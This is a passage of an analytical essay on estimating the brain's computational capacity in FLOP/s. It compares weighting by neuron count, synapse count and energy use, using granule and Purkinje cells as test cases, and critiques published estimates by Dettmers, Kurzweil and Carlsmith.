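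The study also relied entirely on simulations. Dolan notes that the models left out some ion channels found in living cells and that a deeper or shallower network could give different scores. The group hasn't yet applied the index to cells outside the cortex. If dendritic area matters as much in the cerebellum, granule cells would score near the bottom and Purkinje cells near the top.

### Dettmers's neuron

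Dettmers compares a neuron to a convolutional network, an artificial network that slides small filters across its input, with the dendritic branches acting as the filter. Before reaching his total, he gives dimensions for two cerebellar cells. A granule cell has 15 synapses, because each of about four incoming axons makes three or four, and its 4 dendrites have 3 branches each. A Purkinje cell has about 100,000 synapses and 1,000 dendrites, and he applies a factor of 10 for the dendrites' branches.

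The numbers in the total match neither cell:

1.075e21 = 8.6e10 × 200 × (10,000 × 5) × (5 × 50 × 5)

The first term is the number of neurons in the whole brain, 86 billion, and the second is the number of times a second that each neuron does its calculation. The first bracket multiplies 10,000 synapses by five recent time steps. Dettmers gives 5,000 to 15,000 synapses for neurons in the cerebrum, and 10,000 is the middle of that range. The second bracket multiplies 5 branches on each of 50 dendrites by another five time steps. The template therefore most resembles a cortical cell, although the discussion is about the cerebellum, and the formula applies it to every neuron in the brain.

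The same formula with each cell's own dimensions gives very different results.

| Cell | Synapses | Branches | FLOP/s per cell | Total if all 86 billion neurons were like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granule cell | 15 | 12 | 9e5 | 7.7e16 |
| Neuron in the published total | 10,000 | 250 | 1.25e10 | 1.1e21 |
| Purkinje cell | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5e12 | 4.3e23 |

In the published total, each granule cell counts for nearly 14,000 times the computation that its dimensions imply. Summing by cell type would apply the template only to neurons outside the cerebellum, which gives 2.1e20 FLOP/s. The 69 billion granule cells add 6e16 and 30 million Purkinje cells add 1.5e20, for a total of 3.6e20, a third of the published figure. With the 100 million Purkinje cells that Dettmers assumes, the total is 7e20.

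Dettmers writes that the cerebellum carries out almost all of the brain's computation. Scaling one template by neuron count puts the cerebellum's share at 80%, nearly all of it in granule cells, while the sum puts it at about 40%, nearly all in Purkinje cells.

### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied in 2021 that the formula is wrong for any cell. It multiplies synapses by branches, which means doing a separate calculation for every pairing of a synapse with a branch. But most synapses aren't on the branch they are paired with, or even on the same dendrite. Because one dendrite can affect another only through some combined signal, a computer could do one calculation per synapse, then one per branch, and pass the results up the dendritic tree. The number of operations would then be the sum of synapses and branches. For Dettmers's neuron that is 10,250 instead of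 2.5 million, a reduction by a factor of 244.

Byrnes makes a similar point about time. The two fives in the formula pair each recent moment at a synapse with each recent moment at a branch. A simulation could instead store and update a few values that describe the neuron's current state, which would remove most of the factor of 25. The success of the recurrent model of the pyramidal cell supports this. Most synapses have also received no spike in the last few hundred milliseconds, which removes roughly another factor of ten.

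Byrnes estimates that the corrections lower the total by a factor of about 50,000. He asks readers not to divide 1e21 by that number to get his own estimate, because he is arguing only against the original figure. He admits that he has never simulated neurons, but his objection to pairing every synapse with every branch is about arithmetic and requires little knowledge of biology. In a note added in December 2025, he withdrew his support for many details in the reply's opening section, which he wrote when he was new to neuroscience. He stood by his criticism of the 1e21 figure and said he was more confident in it than ever.

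In a comment under Dettmers's post, a reader suggested that a neuron resembles a single filter in one position rather than a whole convolutional layer, which slides its filters across the entire input. Dettmers agreed that this would change his estimate but thought his overall point still stood.

The correction, which adds synapses and branches and removes the factor of 25, also changes the effect of the choice of template cell. A granule cell now needs 5,400 FLOP/s, the neuron in the published total 2.1 million and a Purkinje cell 22 million. The cell-type sum is then 3.6e16, and the Purkinje cells' share of it falls from 41% to 2%. Scaling the middle cell to all 86 billion neurons gives 1.8e17, five times the cell-type sum. The choice of formula affects the estimate far more than the choice of weights here, but weighting by neuron count gives too high a total with either formula.

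### Kurzweil's patch of cerebellum

Kurzweil's estimate has the opposite problem. He reports that a University of Texas simulation of a cerebellar region with about 10,000 neurons took about 1e8 calculations per second. That is 10,000 per second for each neuron, slightly less than Izhikevich's model needs, and multiplying by 1e11 neurons gives 1e15. Kurzweil counts "calculations", which are only loosely comparable to FLOPs.

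The real cerebellum has one Purkinje cell for about every 2,300 granule cells, so a natural patch of 10,000 neurons would contain about four Purkinje cells. The computation per neuron is therefore mostly that of a granule cell. Multiplying it by the number of neurons in the brain assumes that a cortical cell with 9,200 synapses needs no more computation than a granule cell.

Other ways of scaling start from the cerebellum as a whole, which at 10,000 calculations per neuron needs 6.9e14 per second.

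| Scaling from the cerebellum by | Cerebellum's share of the brain | Total (calculations per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 80% | 8.6e14 |
| Mass | 10% | 6.8e15 |
| Synapses | 6.6% | 1.0e16 |

Scaling by synapses gives about 12 times the neuron-based figure, because the average neuron has about 1,940 synapses in the brain as a whole but only about 160 in the cerebellum. If the cerebellum has between 2% and 9% of the brain's synapses, the total is between 7e15 and 3e16.

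These figures may still be too low because a simulated patch, including the pyramidal cell's network, may have far fewer synapses than real tissue. If each Purkinje cell receives one synapse from each granule cell in a patch of 10,000 neurons, it has at most 10,000 inputs instead of 360,000. With four Purkinje cells, and four inputs for each granule cell, the patch has about 80,000 synapses, or 8 per neuron. That works out to 1,250 calculations per second per synapse, or 2e17 calculations per second when scaled to the whole brain. Much of this computation is probably for updating neurons, though, and that part doesn't grow with the number of synapses.

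Dettmers describes another method that Kurzweil used, which multiplies the number of neurons by the synapses per neuron and a firing rate of about 200 spikes a second. With 1.67e14 synapses in the brain, it gives 3.3e16. That is much closer to the cerebellar estimate scaled by synapses than to the one scaled by neurons. But this is weak support for scaling by synapses, because 200 spikes a second is hundreds of times the average rate that the brain's energy supply allows.

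### Which way the error goes

If a neuron's computation is proportional to its number of synapses, multiplying one cell's computation by the number of neurons gives the right total only if that cell has 1,940 synapses, the brain's average. The total is too high if the cell has more synapses and too low if it has fewer.

| Template | Synapses | Total scaled by neurons ÷ total scaled by synapses |
|---|---|---|
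| Granule cell | 4 | 0.002 |
| Average neuron in the cerebellum | 160 | 0.08 |
| Imitation network of the pyramidal cell | 1,278 | 0.66 |
| Average cortical neuron | 9,200 | 4.7 |
| Purkinje cell | 360,000 | 185 |

The imitation network is based on a cortical cell, which should raise the total, but it has so few inputs that it falls just below the average. Whether the estimate is too high or too low depends on the size of the modelled cell, which can be very different from the size of the real one.

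If every neuron needs the same amount of computation however many synapses it has, the ratios in the table measure the error from scaling by synapses instead. A cell-type sum that uses the imitation network for the cortex and Kurzweil's figure for the cerebellum gives 3.2e20 FLOP/s, of which the cerebellum contributes about two millionths. Most of that imbalance comes from the methods, because the network had to reproduce one cell's spikes to the millisecond, however much computation that took, while the Texas simulation used little computation per neuron. With the recurrent model for the cortex, the sum falls to 2.6e17 FLOP/s and the cerebellum's share rises to about 0.3%.

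## Weighting by synapse count

Neurons influence each other mainly through synaptic events. If the brain's computation consists of these events, a neuron with 9,200 inputs does far more of it than a neuron with four. The 69 billion granule cells then contribute little, because together they receive only about 0.2% of the brain's synapses. On this view, they mainly recode signals that arrive on a limited number of fibres.

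The argument has three premises:

1. A neuron computes by combining its inputs, so its computation happens in response to synaptic events.
2. Each synaptic event takes about the same number of FLOPs, whichever cell receives it.
3. The average synapse receives spikes at about the same rate in every type of neuron.

The first two imply that a neuron's share of the brain's computation equals its share of synaptic events. The third replaces events with synapses, which anatomists can count in dead tissue.

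Taken literally, the second premise makes averaging unnecessary. If every event took the same number of FLOPs, every neuron would have the same multiplier on a baseline of one FLOP per event, and we could find it from a single pyramidal cell. Weights matter only because some events may take more FLOPs than others, so the argument depends on a limit to how much they can differ.

### What one event takes

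Carlsmith's lower figure of one FLOP per event covers adding the synapse's weight to the receiving cell's voltage. The input doesn't have to be multiplied by the weight first, as it does in artificial neural networks, because a spike is either present or absent. The addition doesn't need much precision. Carlsmith collects several estimates that a synapse's strength can be described in a few bits, and guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough. This reasoning doesn't depend on the type of cell.

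Real synapses are more complicated. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, suggests that a spike's effect might depend on recent spikes at the same synapse, the concentrations of different ions, the mix of active receptors and neuromodulators (chemicals that adjust how neurons respond). A synapse could then have dozens of possible states. His best guess is 10 to 100 FLOPs per synaptic event. He would find thousands very strange, partly because a synapse has room for a limited number of mechanisms and each of them is noisy.

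Marblestone also points out that slow processes, such as a complicated calculation that changes a synapse's weight over minutes, add few FLOPs per second. Only calculations that a computer must repeat for nearly every spike add much to the FLOPs per event. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Pearlmutter says that the chance of a synapse releasing its transmitter depends on its recent spikes, but he doubts that modelling this takes many more FLOPs, since a synapse probably stores very little information.

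Both men were discussing synapses in general, so their figures don't show whether an event takes more FLOPs in some cells than in others. If an event took 100 FLOPs in a Purkinje cell and one FLOP everywhere else, Purkinje cells would account for 87% of the total at equal firing rates, instead of 6.5%. If it took one FLOP in a Purkinje cell and 100 everywhere else, they would account for less than 0.1%.

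### The limit set by the dendritic tree

Much of the possible difference between cells lies in their dendrites. Quanta Magazine's *Hidden Computational Power Found in the Arms of Neurons* describes how the neuroscientist Christof Koch and others began in the 1980s to model voltage signals that weaken on their way to the soma. This weakening could let separate dendrites process information independently. Each stretch of dendrite might then apply its own non-linear step to its inputs.

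Amodei argues that the number of these non-linear steps grows at most in proportion to the number of inputs. A dendritic tree combines many inputs into one output at the soma. Each time two signals join, the number of separate signals falls by one, so 1,000 inputs can join at most 999 times. If the cell applies one non-linear step at each join, it has fewer steps than inputs. The proportional limit also holds if there is a step at every input.

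In Carlsmith's toy model, a point neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOPs per time step, and a version with ten dendritic sub-units takes 1,120. Each sub-unit adds 11 FLOPs, 10 for its non-linear step and one for adding its result at the soma. The most extreme tree has 1,000 sub-units with one input each. A sub-unit with one input has nothing to add up, so the cell takes 11 FLOPs per input and 10 for the final step at the soma, for a total of 11,010, or about 11 times as many as the point neuron.

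The factor of 11 depends on a non-linear step taking 10 FLOPs, an assumption that Carlsmith considers generous. If the step were a simple threshold that takes one FLOP, dendrites could at most double the computation.

Without the tree structure there would be no such limit. If each of 1,000 sub-units could receive all 1,000 inputs, the additions alone would take a million FLOPs per time step. Marblestone describes the argument as ruling out this case, in which any synapse can communicate with any other and the computation may grow with the square of the number of synapses. Byrnes objected to Dettmers's formula for much the same reason.

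For a simulation that adds every input at every time step, the limit strongly supports weighting by synapse count. Even if granule cells had as many non-linear steps as the tree allows and every other neuron were a point neuron, granule cells would account for only about 2% of the brain's computation. The limit constrains Purkinje cells less. Their share would be 43% if they alone were at the maximum, and 0.6% if every neuron except them were at the maximum.

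The argument has some gaps. A stretch of dendrite could apply several non-linear steps in a row, or a single step could require a lot of computation. Spikes that travel back through the dendrites could let one branch influence another, although the dendritic tree would still limit this influence. Several experts were sympathetic to the argument when Carlsmith described it, but the neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann was sceptical.

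Marblestone thought the seven-layer imitation network of Beniaguev and colleagues might conflict with the tree argument, and wanted to know how thoroughly the group had searched for a smaller one. The network takes about 14,000 FLOPs per input per millisecond, more than a thousand times the limit of 11. The later recurrent model of the same cell takes about 13, which is close to the limit. Most of the apparent conflict therefore came from the network's design.

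### Why the limit fails between spikes

The factor of 11 compares the dendritic model with a point neuron that adds all 1,000 inputs at every time step. On the much smaller baseline of one FLOP per event, the same dendrites have a far larger multiplier. If a neuron has n synapses that each receive r spikes per second, and a computer recalculates its S sub-units and its soma T times per second, then

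FLOP/s = n × r + T × (11 × S + 10)

With 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike per second, and 1,000 time steps per second, an average of one spike arrives per step. The first term then contributes only one FLOP per step, while the second doesn't shrink.

| Dendritic sub-units | FLOPs per step, adding every input | Multiple of the point neuron | FLOPs per step, adding only spikes | Multiple of one FLOP per event |
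|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,010 | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,120 | 1.1 | 121 | 121 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 2.1 | 1,111 | 1,111 |
| 1,000 | 11,010 | 10.9 | 11,011 | 11,011 |

The dendrites need nearly the same number of FLOPs in both cases, but the saving on inputs removes almost all the other FLOPs. The multiplier also depends on the firing rate, so it has no fixed maximum. At 0.1 spikes per second, 100 sub-units multiply the FLOPs needed by about 11,000.

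A program could avoid much of this by recalculating a sub-unit only when it receives a spike. Each event would then take one FLOP for the addition, 10 for the sub-unit's step, one for updating the sum at the soma and 10 for the final step, a total of 22 however many sub-units the cell has. This method works only if the program can calculate in a single step what the sub-unit did between spikes, which would be harder for a dendritic event that lasts many milliseconds.

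If sub-units do need constant updating, synapse weights may still be right, depending on how the number of sub-units varies with cell size. If there is one sub-unit for every 100 synapses, computation stays nearly proportional to synapse count, and firing rates hardly affect it. If cells have a fixed number of sub-units, each large neuron needs about the same computation, and the weights move towards neuron count.

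Expert opinion favours small numbers of sub-units per neuron. In the endnotes to Carlsmith's report, Open Philanthropy quotes Anthony Zador, who spent much of his doctorate on the idea that dendrites are the key difference between brains and artificial networks. He came to think that a handful of artificial neurons could replace each biological one. Stephen Baccus recalled that Bartlett Mel had estimated around five sub-units per neuron, and Markus Meister suggested that two point neurons account for much of what a pyramidal cell does.

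The table below applies the formula to the whole brain at one spike per second per synapse and 1,000 steps per second. Granule cells have no sub-units in either of the last two rows.

| Assumption | Cortical neurons | Granule cells | Purkinje cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of synapses | 90% | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| One sub-unit per 100 synapses | 87% | 4% | 6% |
| Five sub-units in every other neuron | 62% | 35% | 0.7% |

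With five sub-units per neuron, granule cells again have a large share of the total, even though each cell only applies its final step every millisecond. The view that dendrites add little, which some experts hold, therefore supports weighting by synapse count less than it first appears to, unless the program also skips the steps in which a granule cell receives no input.

### The average hidden in "neurons times synapses"

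Most published estimates in this family start from the number of synapses, so they seem to avoid averaging over neurons. Carlsmith lists several, including those by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle (1989), the chip designer Carver Mead (1990), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas (1996), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), Kurzweil (1999), the computer scientist Alan Dix (2005) and the physicist Max Tegmark (2017). Each multiplies a number of synapses by a firing rate and assigns some unit of computation to the result.

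But five of the seven got the number of synapses by multiplying neurons by synapses per neuron, which is correct if the second number is the average over all neurons. The average from the regional counts is about 1,940, but hardly any neurons have close to that many, because four-fifths have about four and most of the rest have thousands. Using 10,000 applies a figure that suits a large cortical neuron to every granule cell.

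| Estimate | Neurons × synapses per neuron | Synapses | Multiple of the regional sum (1.67e14) | Spikes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freitas | 1e10 × 1,000 | 1e13 | 0.06 | 10 |
| Dix | 1e10 × 10,000 | 1e14 | 0.6 | 100 |
| Kurzweil | 1e11 × 1,000 | 1e14 | 0.6 | 200 |
| Bostrom | 1e11 × 5,000 | 5e14 | 3 | 100 |
| Tegmark | 1e11 × 10,000 | 1e15 | 6 | 1 |
| Merkle | given directly | 1e15 | 6 | 10 |
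| Mead | given directly | 1e16 | 60 | 10 |

Tegmark's estimate of 1e15 FLOP/s applies an average of 10,000 synapses to every neuron, which is 2,500 times the actual number for a granule cell. Because about 80% of neurons are in the cerebellum, this average assigns the cerebellum about 80% of the computation, the same share as weighting by neuron count. Summing synapses by region instead, at the same firing rate, lowers the total to 1.7e14 FLOP/s and the cerebellum's share to under 7%.

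Dix's synapse count comes much closer. His figure of 1e10 neurons is far too low for the whole brain but nearer to the number in the cortex, where 10,000 synapses per neuron is about right. For the whole brain, the low neuron count and the high number of synapses per neuron roughly cancel, so his total of 1e16 is high mainly because he assumes 100 spikes per second.

Mead's estimate also appears to contain an error, as Carlsmith notes, since 1e16 synapses at ten spikes per second make 1e17 operations, not the 1e16 that Mead reports.

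Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 study of brain emulation, which estimates the computing power needed at different levels of detail, also has an unstated average number of synapses per neuron. It estimates 1e18 FLOP/s for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith points out that the method the study uses elsewhere would multiply 1e15 simulated parts by 10 FLOPs and 1,000 time steps per second, giving 1e19 FLOP/s. The 1e15 parts correspond to 1e11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each. With 1.67e14 synapses instead, the same method gives 1.7e18 FLOP/s, close to the published figure.

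Carlsmith's count of 1e14 to 1e15 synapses also matches 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for each of 1e11 neurons, and he cites a textbook that makes this calculation. The regional sum is near the bottom of his range. At 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, it gives 1.7e13 to 1.7e14 events per second, compared with his 1e13 to 1e15. The correction lowers the top of the range by a factor of six, which is small next to his uncertainty about the FLOPs per event. It matters more for claims about where in the brain the computation happens.

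### A sum over regions and cell types

In *Non-Destructive Whole-Brain Monitoring Using Nanorobots*, Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas (2012) avoided the hidden average by estimating spike rates and bit rates for neurons in the brain's main regions and adding them up. They wanted to know how much data hypothetical medical robots would have to transmit if there were one at every synapse. They estimated that (4.31 ± 0.86) × 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses per second, carrying (5.52 ± 1.13) × 10¹⁶ bits per second.

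One approach is to look for the parts of the brain that change the spikes passing through them in some relevant way. There is reportedly general agreement that neurons and synapses qualify, but disagreement about dendritic trees, axons, proteins and microtubules (tiny tubes inside cells). Synapses were chosen as the most relevant because they both process signals and take part in learning and memory. This suggests that synapses are important, but it doesn't show that they all do the same amount of computation.

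Their method is better than a single multiplication, but their rates look much too high. Martins, Erlhagen and Freitas later gave the same spike total alongside 2.42e14 synapses in *Human Connectome Mapping and Monitoring Using Neuronanorobots*, or about 18 spikes per second at each synapse. By Lennie's calculation, an average of a tenth of that rate would already exceed the brain's energy supply. Even 13 spikes per second in every neuron would use more energy than the whole body does. Summing over regions removes the error from averaging synapse counts, but not errors in firing rates.

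Some of the excess may come from how researchers record neurons. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells and miss the rest. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

Martins and colleagues also warn that their total may count the same information many times, because each neuron sends its spikes to thousands of synapses and a robot at each synapse would report the same spike. This makes their figure an upper limit on the data the robots would need to send. It doesn't mean the brain does less computation, since one spike can have a different effect at each synapse, depending on the synapse's weight and which other inputs arrive with it.

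### Synapses that receive few spikes

The third premise allows an estimator to count synapses instead of events. It can still hold when some neurons are silent. If their axons reach every type of cell in equal proportion, each type loses the same fraction of its events and the weights don't change. The premise fails when quiet neurons send most of their spikes to one type of cell.

Purkinje cells are the clearest case, because nearly all their inputs come from granule cells. A Purkinje cell can be active while most of its inputs are quiet, and the number of synaptic events it receives depends only on its inputs. Granule cells may have the opposite imbalance, with few synapses but active mossy fibre inputs.

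| Spikes per second at each granule-cell input | At each Purkinje-cell input | At each synapse elsewhere | Granule cells' share of events | Purkinje cells' share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 6.5% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 8% | 6% |
| 50 | 3 | 0.16 | 19% | 46% |

The cerebellum's share of synapses is the same in every row, but its share of synaptic events ranges from under 1% to 65%. The last row is an extreme case because it combines the granule cell firing rate in Howarth and colleagues' rat model with Lennie's low, energy-based estimate for the human cortex. It is also hard to reconcile with the cerebellum's small share of the brain's energy use, since synaptic events use energy. Still, firing rates could change the weights more than the uncertainty about how many synapses a Purkinje cell has.

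A spike can also arrive and have little or no effect. Carlsmith cites a textbook in which a release site's average chance of releasing transmitter when a spike arrives ranges from less than 10% to more than 90%. If a simulation needs the addition only when release happens, unreliable synapses need fewer additions, though the computer must still compute each time whether release occurs. Any difference in average reliability between cell types would change the weights.

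Learning can weaken synapses for longer. The axons of granule cells are called parallel fibres, and each Purkinje cell's single input from the brainstem is called a climbing fibre. When a parallel fibre and the climbing fibre are active at nearly the same time, the parallel fibre's synapse on the Purkinje cell undergoes a lasting weakening (Gilbert and Miall, 2021). A synapse that becomes weak enough is effectively silent, but anatomists would still count its spine. For illustration, if 80% of the parallel-fibre synapses were silent, Purkinje cells' share of the brain's working synapses would fall from 6.5% to 1.4%.

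A simulation that only has to reproduce a trained skill could leave out silent synapses, which have a weight of zero, as engineers do with some artificial networks. If the simulation also has to learn, it must keep track of them in case new experience strengthens them again.

Learning may also make plain synapse counts more accurate than event counts. Some models give each synapse several internal variables that change on different timescales, and these may need updating even when no spikes arrive. Silent synapses would then count as much as active ones. At one FLOP per synapse ten times a second, the updates would take 1.7e15 FLOP/s across the brain, ten times as much as synaptic events at one spike per second and one FLOP per event.

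The neuroscientist Konrad Kording suggested to Carlsmith that the brain may also learn by adjusting ion channels, which greatly outnumber synapses. If each channel or group of channels needed its own updates, each type of neuron should be weighted by its number of channels or groups, which neither neuron counts nor synapse counts give directly.

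## Weighting by energy share

An estimator who weights by neurons or synapses must decide beforehand which parts of the brain do the computing. Weighting by energy seems to avoid that decision. A PET scan measures a region's glucose use whatever the glucose is used for, so an energy weight would cover dendrites, glia and chemical signals even where nobody knows how they work.

The argument for weighting by energy share starts from the premise that the brain's energy is scarce. The human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of its energy, and nearly 50% in infants, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) calculates that if all neurons averaged more than 3.1 spikes per second, the brain would use more energy than it normally does. That limit is looser than Lennie's 1.8, but still tight. The argument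 also assumes that natural selection directs scarce energy to where it yields most, because an animal that feeds an idle region loses out to one that doesn't. If that yield is useful computation, a region's share of the energy should indicate its share of the computation.

Carlsmith applies part of this argument to dendrites. The researchers who found that dendrites spike five to ten times as often as somas suggested that these spikes might dominate the brain's energy consumption. Carlsmith infers that, if so, the spikes are probably important for something, since energy is scarce. This inference is reasonable, but it shows only that a process matters. Weighting by energy share also requires that a process's energy use indicate how much it computes.

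David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute thinks the brain's high energy use is a reason to presume that evolution has optimised it. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he adds that nobody can yet say precisely what problem the brain would be solving.

### Marginal and average returns

Let Eₖ be the energy that region k uses and Cₖ the useful computation it does. If moving a joule from the cortex to the cerebellum would add more computation than it removed, selection favours the move. The gains run out when one more joule adds the same amount everywhere:

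dCₖ / dEₖ = λ, the same for every region

This is the marginal return, but energy weights require the average return, Cₖ / Eₖ, to be the same in every region, which the premises don't imply.

To see how far apart the two can be, suppose that returns diminish as Cₖ = aₖ × Eₖ^αₖ, where αₖ is between 0 and 1. The marginal return is then αₖ × Cₖ / Eₖ, and setting it equal to λ gives

Cₖ = λ × Eₖ / αₖ

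A region with a small exponent gains much more computation from its first joules than from its last, so its average return on energy is far above its marginal return. Nobody has measured the exponents, but if they are 0.9 everywhere, a cerebellum that uses 12.5% of the energy does 12.5% of the computation. If the exponent is 0.45 in the cerebellum and 0.9 elsewhere, the cerebellum does 22% of the computation, and if the values are swapped, it does 7%.

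If a region must spend energy Fₖ to keep its cells alive before it can compute anything, its computation is proportional to (Eₖ − Fₖ) / αₖ, so weighting by energy share also overstates the computation done by regions with high upkeep.

Marginal and average returns are equal when the current at a synapse is the size that maximises C / E, because the slope of that ratio is then zero. There is some evidence that this happens at the synapse that passes signals from the retina to the thalamus. *Energy-efficient information transfer at thalamocortical synapses* describes earlier experiments on this synapse, which found that larger currents in the receiving cell would transmit more information, but that currents larger or smaller than the natural size transmit less information per unit of energy. If every synapse in the brain operated at its own most efficient point, and extra energy went into adding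 equally efficient synapses, equal marginal returns would guarantee equal average returns.

That assumption may not hold across the whole brain. The experiments were on a relay synapse, which mostly passes a signal on, and a second synapse carrying the same signal may add little. Efficiency also seems to vary with cell size. *Metabolic Energy of Action Potentials Modulated by Spike Frequency Adaptation* cites work by Sengupta and colleagues in which larger cells used more energy per spike and used it less efficiently. This suggests that Purkinje cells use energy less efficiently than granule cells.

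Another gap concerns the meaning of "useful". Natural selection favours survival, so it equalises the survival value of an extra joule. A circuit that makes a few simple decisions about breathing may justify its energy use as much as one that does a great deal of arithmetic to recognise faces. Even a perfectly optimised brain could therefore perform very different numbers of FLOPs per joule in different regions.

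### Where the cerebellum's energy goes

The cerebellum is the best place to test the argument because its energy use has been estimated for each type of cell. In *Matching energy supply and expenditure to computation in the cerebellum*, Howarth, Peppiatt and colleagues (2006) assumed that energy supply limits the processing power of any computing device. They used published anatomy and recordings from the rat to calculate how many ions enter each type of cell and how much ATP the cell needs to pump them out.

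Estimates of the energy used for signalling in the cerebellar cortex have fallen with each revision. The 2006 calculation gave about 27 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute, which is more than the measured use of the whole tissue. The 2010 version gave 16.5 and the 2012 version 12.8. The 2012 drop came from evidence that spikes in mammalian neurons waste much less energy than spikes in the squid's giant axon, the source of the older assumption. The estimated ratio of a Purkinje cell's energy use to a granule cell's has been steadier, at about 53 in 2006, 72 in 2010 and 62 in 2012.

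The 2012 figures from Howarth and colleagues for signalling energy are:

| Use of signalling energy (rat) | Cerebral cortex | Cerebellar cortex | One granule cell | One Purkinje cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 20% | 54% | 71% | 9% |
| Spikes | 21% | 17% | 10% | 52% |
| Currents through receptors in receiving cells | 50% | 22% | 17% | 38% |
| Releasing and recycling transmitter | 9% | 7% | about 2% | about 1% |
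| Total | 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute | 12.8 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute | 1.32e8 ATP molecules per second | 8.19e9 ATP molecules per second |

Granule cells use so much energy to maintain their resting voltage because each has an axon about 4.5 millimetres long, whose membrane leaks ions even when no spike is passing. The rat model has 274 granule cells for each Purkinje cell. Together, the granule cells use 67% of the cerebellar cortex's signalling energy, Purkinje cells use 15%, and other neurons and glia use the rest.

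*Beyond synaptic plasticity* gives three reasons why granule cells might still use little energy: their axons are about as thin as they can be, they fire in short bursts, and perhaps 1% are active at any time. But if 71% of a granule cell's signalling energy goes on maintaining its resting voltage, a cell that never fired or received an input would still use most of its usual energy.

By these numbers, energy weights fall in an odd position between neuron-count and synapse-count weights. The table below divides the rat's cerebellar computation between granule and Purkinje cells only, using the model's 26,000 active inputs per Purkinje cell.

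| Weighting | Granule cells | Purkinje cells |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| All signalling energy | 82% | 18% |
| Energy for receptor currents only | 66% | 34% |
| Active synapses | 4% | 96% |

Energy weights give results close to synapse weights across the whole brain, but closer to neuron weights inside the cerebellum. The third row differs greatly from the fourth because a granule cell has few inputs, but they are highly active. By this budget, each of these inputs uses about 47 times as much energy on receptor currents as an active input to a Purkinje cell does.

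The rat shares don't transfer directly to humans, who have about 2,300 granule cells per Purkinje cell. If each human cell used as much energy as its rat counterpart, Purkinje cells' share would fall below 3%. Human Purkinje cells are much larger than rat ones, which raises the share by an unknown amount. With a multiplier of 1,000 for Purkinje cells and 1 for everything else, the brain's energy-weighted average is about 20 if Purkinje cells use 15% of the cerebellum's energy and about 5 if they use 3%.

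Several inputs to the budget are also guesses. Howarth and colleagues assume that 85% of the synapses from granule cells to Purkinje cells are silent after learning, and activating all of them would raise the cerebellar total by 38%. The electrical properties of the granule cell's axon come from measurements in the hippocampus. Giving the axon the same properties per unit area as the cell body would multiply the total by 3.5, which can't be right because it far exceeds the tissue's measured energy use. Smaller errors in these properties would be harder to detect.

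### Upkeep

The budgets above leave out upkeep, such as building proteins and moving materials along axons. For the cerebellum, Howarth and colleagues subtract signalling from the measured total and attribute the remaining 38% to upkeep. For the cerebral cortex they assume 25%, but their total then falls short of the measured range. If upkeep accounted for the whole shortfall, it would use 38% to 59% of cortical energy. Published estimates for the brain generally range from 25% to 50%.

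If an estimator excludes the energy spent on upkeep and on maintaining the resting voltage, on the view that neither computes anything, about 28% of the rat cerebellum's energy use and 60% of the cortex's remain. Applying these fractions to the human scans lowers the cerebellum's share of the energy used by cerebellar and cortical grey matter from about 18% to 9%. Counting only receptor currents lowers it to 7 or 8%, close to the cerebellum's share of synapses.

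*Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) reports that energy use per synapse stays nearly constant as a brain region develops, even while the number of synapses rises and falls. In the primate cortex a synapse uses about 7e-13 micromoles of glucose per minute. At that rate the human cortex's 1.5e14 synapses would use 105 micromoles a minute, half of what its grey matter consumes, and the cerebellum's 1.1e13 would use 7.7, or 17%. Howarth and colleagues attribute 44% of total energy use in the rat cerebral cortex and 18% in the rat cerebellum to synaptic processes. The agreement is closer than one would expect from such rough inputs, especially across species. But it suggests that the cerebellum's energy share exceeds its synapse share mainly because keeping its enormous number of axons charged takes so much energy.

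It isn't obvious that an estimate should exclude the energy neurons use to maintain their resting voltage. A neuron without a resting voltage couldn't respond to inputs, and a simulation that updates silent neurons uses FLOPs on them. Whether to exclude this energy depends on what counts as computation, and researchers disagree about that even for a single cortical cell.

### Communication and computation

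Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, define computation more narrowly. They estimate that computation in the human cortex uses 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication uses 3.5. Balasubramanian (2021), in *Brain power*, a commentary on the result, explains that communication moves information unchanged, as the optic nerve does, while computation transforms inputs into an output. Levy and Calvert treat computation as a neuron estimating something about the world and expressing its estimate in the time between spikes. They calculated the energy this uses by adding up the ATP needed to restore ions after the excitatory currents that build up between one spike and the next. Their figure for communication includes the energy used to maintain axons' resting voltage, produce spikes and recycle transmitter packets.

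On this accounting, energy use in the cortex is mostly a measure of wiring. Computation takes about 3% of the power used for computation and communication combined, and even that figure depends on how the two are defined. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), estimated that communication uses over 20 times as much energy as computation, rather than 35 times. Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) separated the two inside a neuron and attributed 99.998% of the energy to communication. Computation's estimated share therefore varies by a factor of more than a thousand between analyses Levy co-authored.

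The 3% is hard to reconcile with Howarth and colleagues' budget, which assigns half of cortical signalling energy to receptor currents in receiving cells. Those currents seem to be the ones Levy and Calvert count as computation. But Balasubramanian describes spikes and their effects on receiving cells, which dominated an older budget, as communication in Levy and Calvert's framework. He also advises later researchers to examine their assumptions about what counts as computation. The Santa Fe Institute's *Virtual workshop takes hard think about thinking* reports his view that much of what classical neuroscience calls computation is really communication.

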